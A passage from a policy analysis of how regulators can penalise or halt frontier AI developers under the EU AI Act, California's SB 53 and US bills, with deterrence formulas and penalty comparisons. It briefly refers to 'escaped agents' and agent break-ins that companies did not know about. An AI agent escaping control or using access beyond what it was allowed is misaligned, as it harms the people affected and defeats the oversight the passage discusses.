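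American pressure is not a veto, since it did not prevent Google's fine, but it may still make officials hesitate. Companies that expect hesitation have less reason to answer questions fully. Touzet's group is right that the strongest sanctions have to be credible. But losing the first case would also damage credibility, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101.

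A narrow breach that is easy to prove would therefore make a better first case than the escaped agents. If a company still has no training-data summary after two requests, the Commission can prove the breach from public documents. A fine would do little directly for safety, but it would show that companies can be penalized for ignoring the office. Meanwhile, the office could evaluate the most capable models without opening a case. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the office is already building secure environments for its own tests.

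### SB 53's first year

California's law gives officials far fewer options. According to National Law Review, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

The best-known complaint came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. If such a case went to court, the outcome would depend on how the court interpreted the company's own wording.

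That allegation is not a finding, and no penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 seems to have become public in the law's first eleven months. An investigation could be under way without the public knowing. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating, but she didn't name them or the laws they were using. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised yearly summaries of employees' reports, which will give some idea of how many warnings the state receives.

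### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when

$$pF > G$$

where $F$ is the fine, $p$ the chance that the regulator detects the breach and proves it, and $G$ what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, though the company hasn't confirmed this. The table compares that figure with the maximum penalties in several laws and bills. These include the penalties in a US Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026) and the EU's penalty for prohibited AI practices, such as apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

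| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Equivalent at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes of revenue |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | 2 minutes of each day's revenue |
| FRONTIER bill | $1 million per day of a violation | 8 minutes of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act, model providers | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days of revenue, or $1.95 billion |
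| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% of yearly turnover or €35 million | 26 days of revenue, or $4.55 billion |

Suppose a company with \$65 billion in annual revenue could gain \$100 million, less than 2% of one month's revenue, by skipping a required test and releasing a model early. California's maximum penalty for a single violation, \$1 million, would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out, because the gain is a hundred times larger. The EU's maximum, \$1.95 billion, would deter it if the chance of detection and proof exceeded about 5%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the company expected a tenth of it, or \$195 million, the chance would have to exceed 51%.

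The European cap is also lower than it looks for a fast-growing company, because the Commission calculates it from turnover in the previous financial year. If revenue has tripled since then, a 3% cap equals 1% of the company's current revenue. For a laboratory with little revenue, the cap is €15 million, which an investor might treat as a minor cost.

Fines are not the only thing a company stands to lose. With $R$ for the damage to its reputation and $M$ for lost access to a market, the condition becomes

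$$p(F+R+M) > G$$

If a company earned a fifth of \$65 billion in Europe, a 30-day ban on European sales would cost it about \$1.07 billion, more than half the maximum fine. Damage to reputation is harder to estimate. A finding that a company lied about a safety test could make banks and hospitals reconsider their contracts, even if the penalty were only \$1 million. Reputational damage is the main way SB 53 could deter the largest developers, and it depends on the attorney general bringing cases in public.

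This arithmetic doesn't apply to breaches that nobody chose. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A larger fine for break-ins would give such a company a reason to supervise its agents, but only if managers had thought about the danger beforehand. Regulators can influence these companies more directly by enforcing duties to keep logs and monitor agents, because they can see a failure to do either before anyone is harmed.

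### How long cases take

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a useful test of how quickly the Commission can impose a fine. The Commission enforces it through similar steps, from information requests to preliminary findings to fines, although the cap on fines is 6% of turnover.

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act to the social network X. It opened formal proceedings in December 2023, published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million in December 2025. The fine came almost two years after proceedings opened and about 17 months after the preliminary findings. Other parts of the investigation, including one on illegal content, were still open.

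If the Commission opened a case against a model provider in January 2027 and took as long, it would impose the fine around the end of 2028. The company would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The fine could still influence how it tested the next one, but a fine deters less when the company pays it two years later. If the company can earn 15% a year on its money in the meantime, a \$1.95 billion fine in two years costs it the same as about \$1.47 billion today.

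AI cases may take less time than the X case, in which the Commission was applying a new law for the first time and the questions about design and advertising were broad. But the AI Office has a small staff, and evidence about a model's capabilities is harder to interpret than a missing advertising archive. The procedural rules for AI cases give a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and limit its written reply to 50 pages, so this step need not take long. The Commission will spend most of the time gathering evidence and writing a decision that can withstand a court challenge.

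The Commission is unlikely to run out of time to impose a fine. It has five years from a breach, and each information request restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court.

The European Commission can get results much faster when it threatens to stop something. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards while it investigated. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and that August, 105 days after the case began, it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The rewards were a small part of TikTok's business, and an AI developer would fight much harder to keep its main model on sale.

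### Who can order a halt

The EU has a similar emergency power for AI models. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs prima facie evidence of a breach (enough to suggest one on a first look) and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The rules don't specify how long an order may last. A provider can challenge an order in the EU courts, but the order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

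Because interim measures require a breach, the Commission cannot use them if a provider has followed every rule and someone then finds that its model can help make a pathogen. It would have to rely on Article 93, which in extreme cases allows it to ask for a recall without first proving fault.

A provider might also challenge the power itself. The Commission created it in an implementing act, which cannot add anything essential to a law. The AI Act authorised "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines, and a company could argue that banning a model goes well beyond those. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already lets it restrict models, so the implementing act only lets it use an existing power faster. Legislators would reduce this risk by writing the emergency power into the Act.

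The federal FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue 45-day and 90-day orders against an imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer had broken a rule. The developer could challenge a final order in court. New York's and California's frontier laws do not expressly give any official the power to halt a model.

How much evidence an official should need depends on the cost of being wrong. Let $C$ be the cost of a halt, $H$ the harm if a catastrophe happens and $\Delta p$ the amount by which the halt reduces its probability. The halt is worthwhile when

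$$\Delta p \times H > C$$

For the company in the earlier example, seven days without European sales would cost about \$250 million. If the possible harm is \$100 billion, the halt only has to reduce the probability of catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point to be worthwhile. This calculation leaves out losses to customers, some of whom may use the model in hospitals or to defend computer networks, so the real threshold should be higher. A three-month halt costs about thirteen times as much as a one-week halt and needs correspondingly better evidence.

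Emergency orders should start short and expire automatically, and officials should need stronger evidence each time they renew one. Without an expiry date, officials who fear blame for ending an order too soon have a reason to leave it in place. A company subject to an order should be able to get a hearing before a judge within days.

An order also has to stop the right activity. Several of the 2026 incidents occurred while companies were training or testing models, so a ban on sales would not have prevented them. The EU's list of interim measures is not exhaustive, so the Commission might be able to order a company to stop a test, but nobody has tried this on a company outside Europe. Soares notes that US lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to include a mechanism for suspending or shutting down their models. This would make an order easier to carry out, but it would not work on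 copies people had already downloaded.

Companies sometimes halt work without a regulator's order. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the two companies' leaders pointed to their own recent pauses in testing and releases when they called for stricter rules on 30 November. A company can pause faster than any regulator could order it to, because it sees the evidence first. But it also decides by itself when to resume, and a competitor that doesn't pause may gain from its caution.

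### Punishing breaches without discouraging reports

The most serious objection to hard enforcement is that companies that fear punishment will tell regulators less in incident reports and all other filings.

Whether a company reports depends on the difference between the penalties for reporting and for hiding. Let $F_b$ be the fine for the breach itself, $F_c$ an extra fine for concealing it, $s$ the share of $F_b$ that a company pays if it reports promptly, and $p$ the chance that the regulator would discover the breach anyway. Reporting is cheaper when

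$$sF_b < p(F_b+F_c)$$

If a concealed breach has a 10% chance of being discovered and a company that reports gets no reduction, the extra fine for concealment must be more than nine times the fine for the breach for reporting to cost less on average. If prompt reporting reduces the fine by 90%, any extra fine for concealment is enough. Fines can therefore be high without discouraging reports, as long as companies that report breaches pay much less than companies caught concealing them.

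The EU's rules only partly achieve this. Article 101 sets the same 3% cap for breaching the Act and for giving misleading answers about the breach. If the Commission fined an honestly reported breach close to the maximum, it could fine a company that lied only slightly more. Under the Article, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the code of practice, but the Article doesn't mention prompt reporting.

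Competition law offers a precedent for reducing fines when companies report themselves. The Commission gives immunity from fines to the first member of a cartel that exposes it, and reduces fines for others that provide useful evidence. The policy works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI developer usually has no accomplice, so it has a similar reason to report an incident only if employees, victims or the regulator's own tests could reveal it. To qualify for a reduced fine, an AI company should therefore have to report the incident before the regulator asks and give a full account.

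The EU's experience so far gives little support to the idea that mild enforcement brings full disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent its requests after finding the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. By November, the Commission had issued no fines and had received an answer to a formal request, but it still lacked a complete account. The companies may not have had one to give, so this is weak evidence that they were withholding anything. But the case suggests that a regulator needs the power to demand answers and penalise false ones, even while it treats honest reports leniently.
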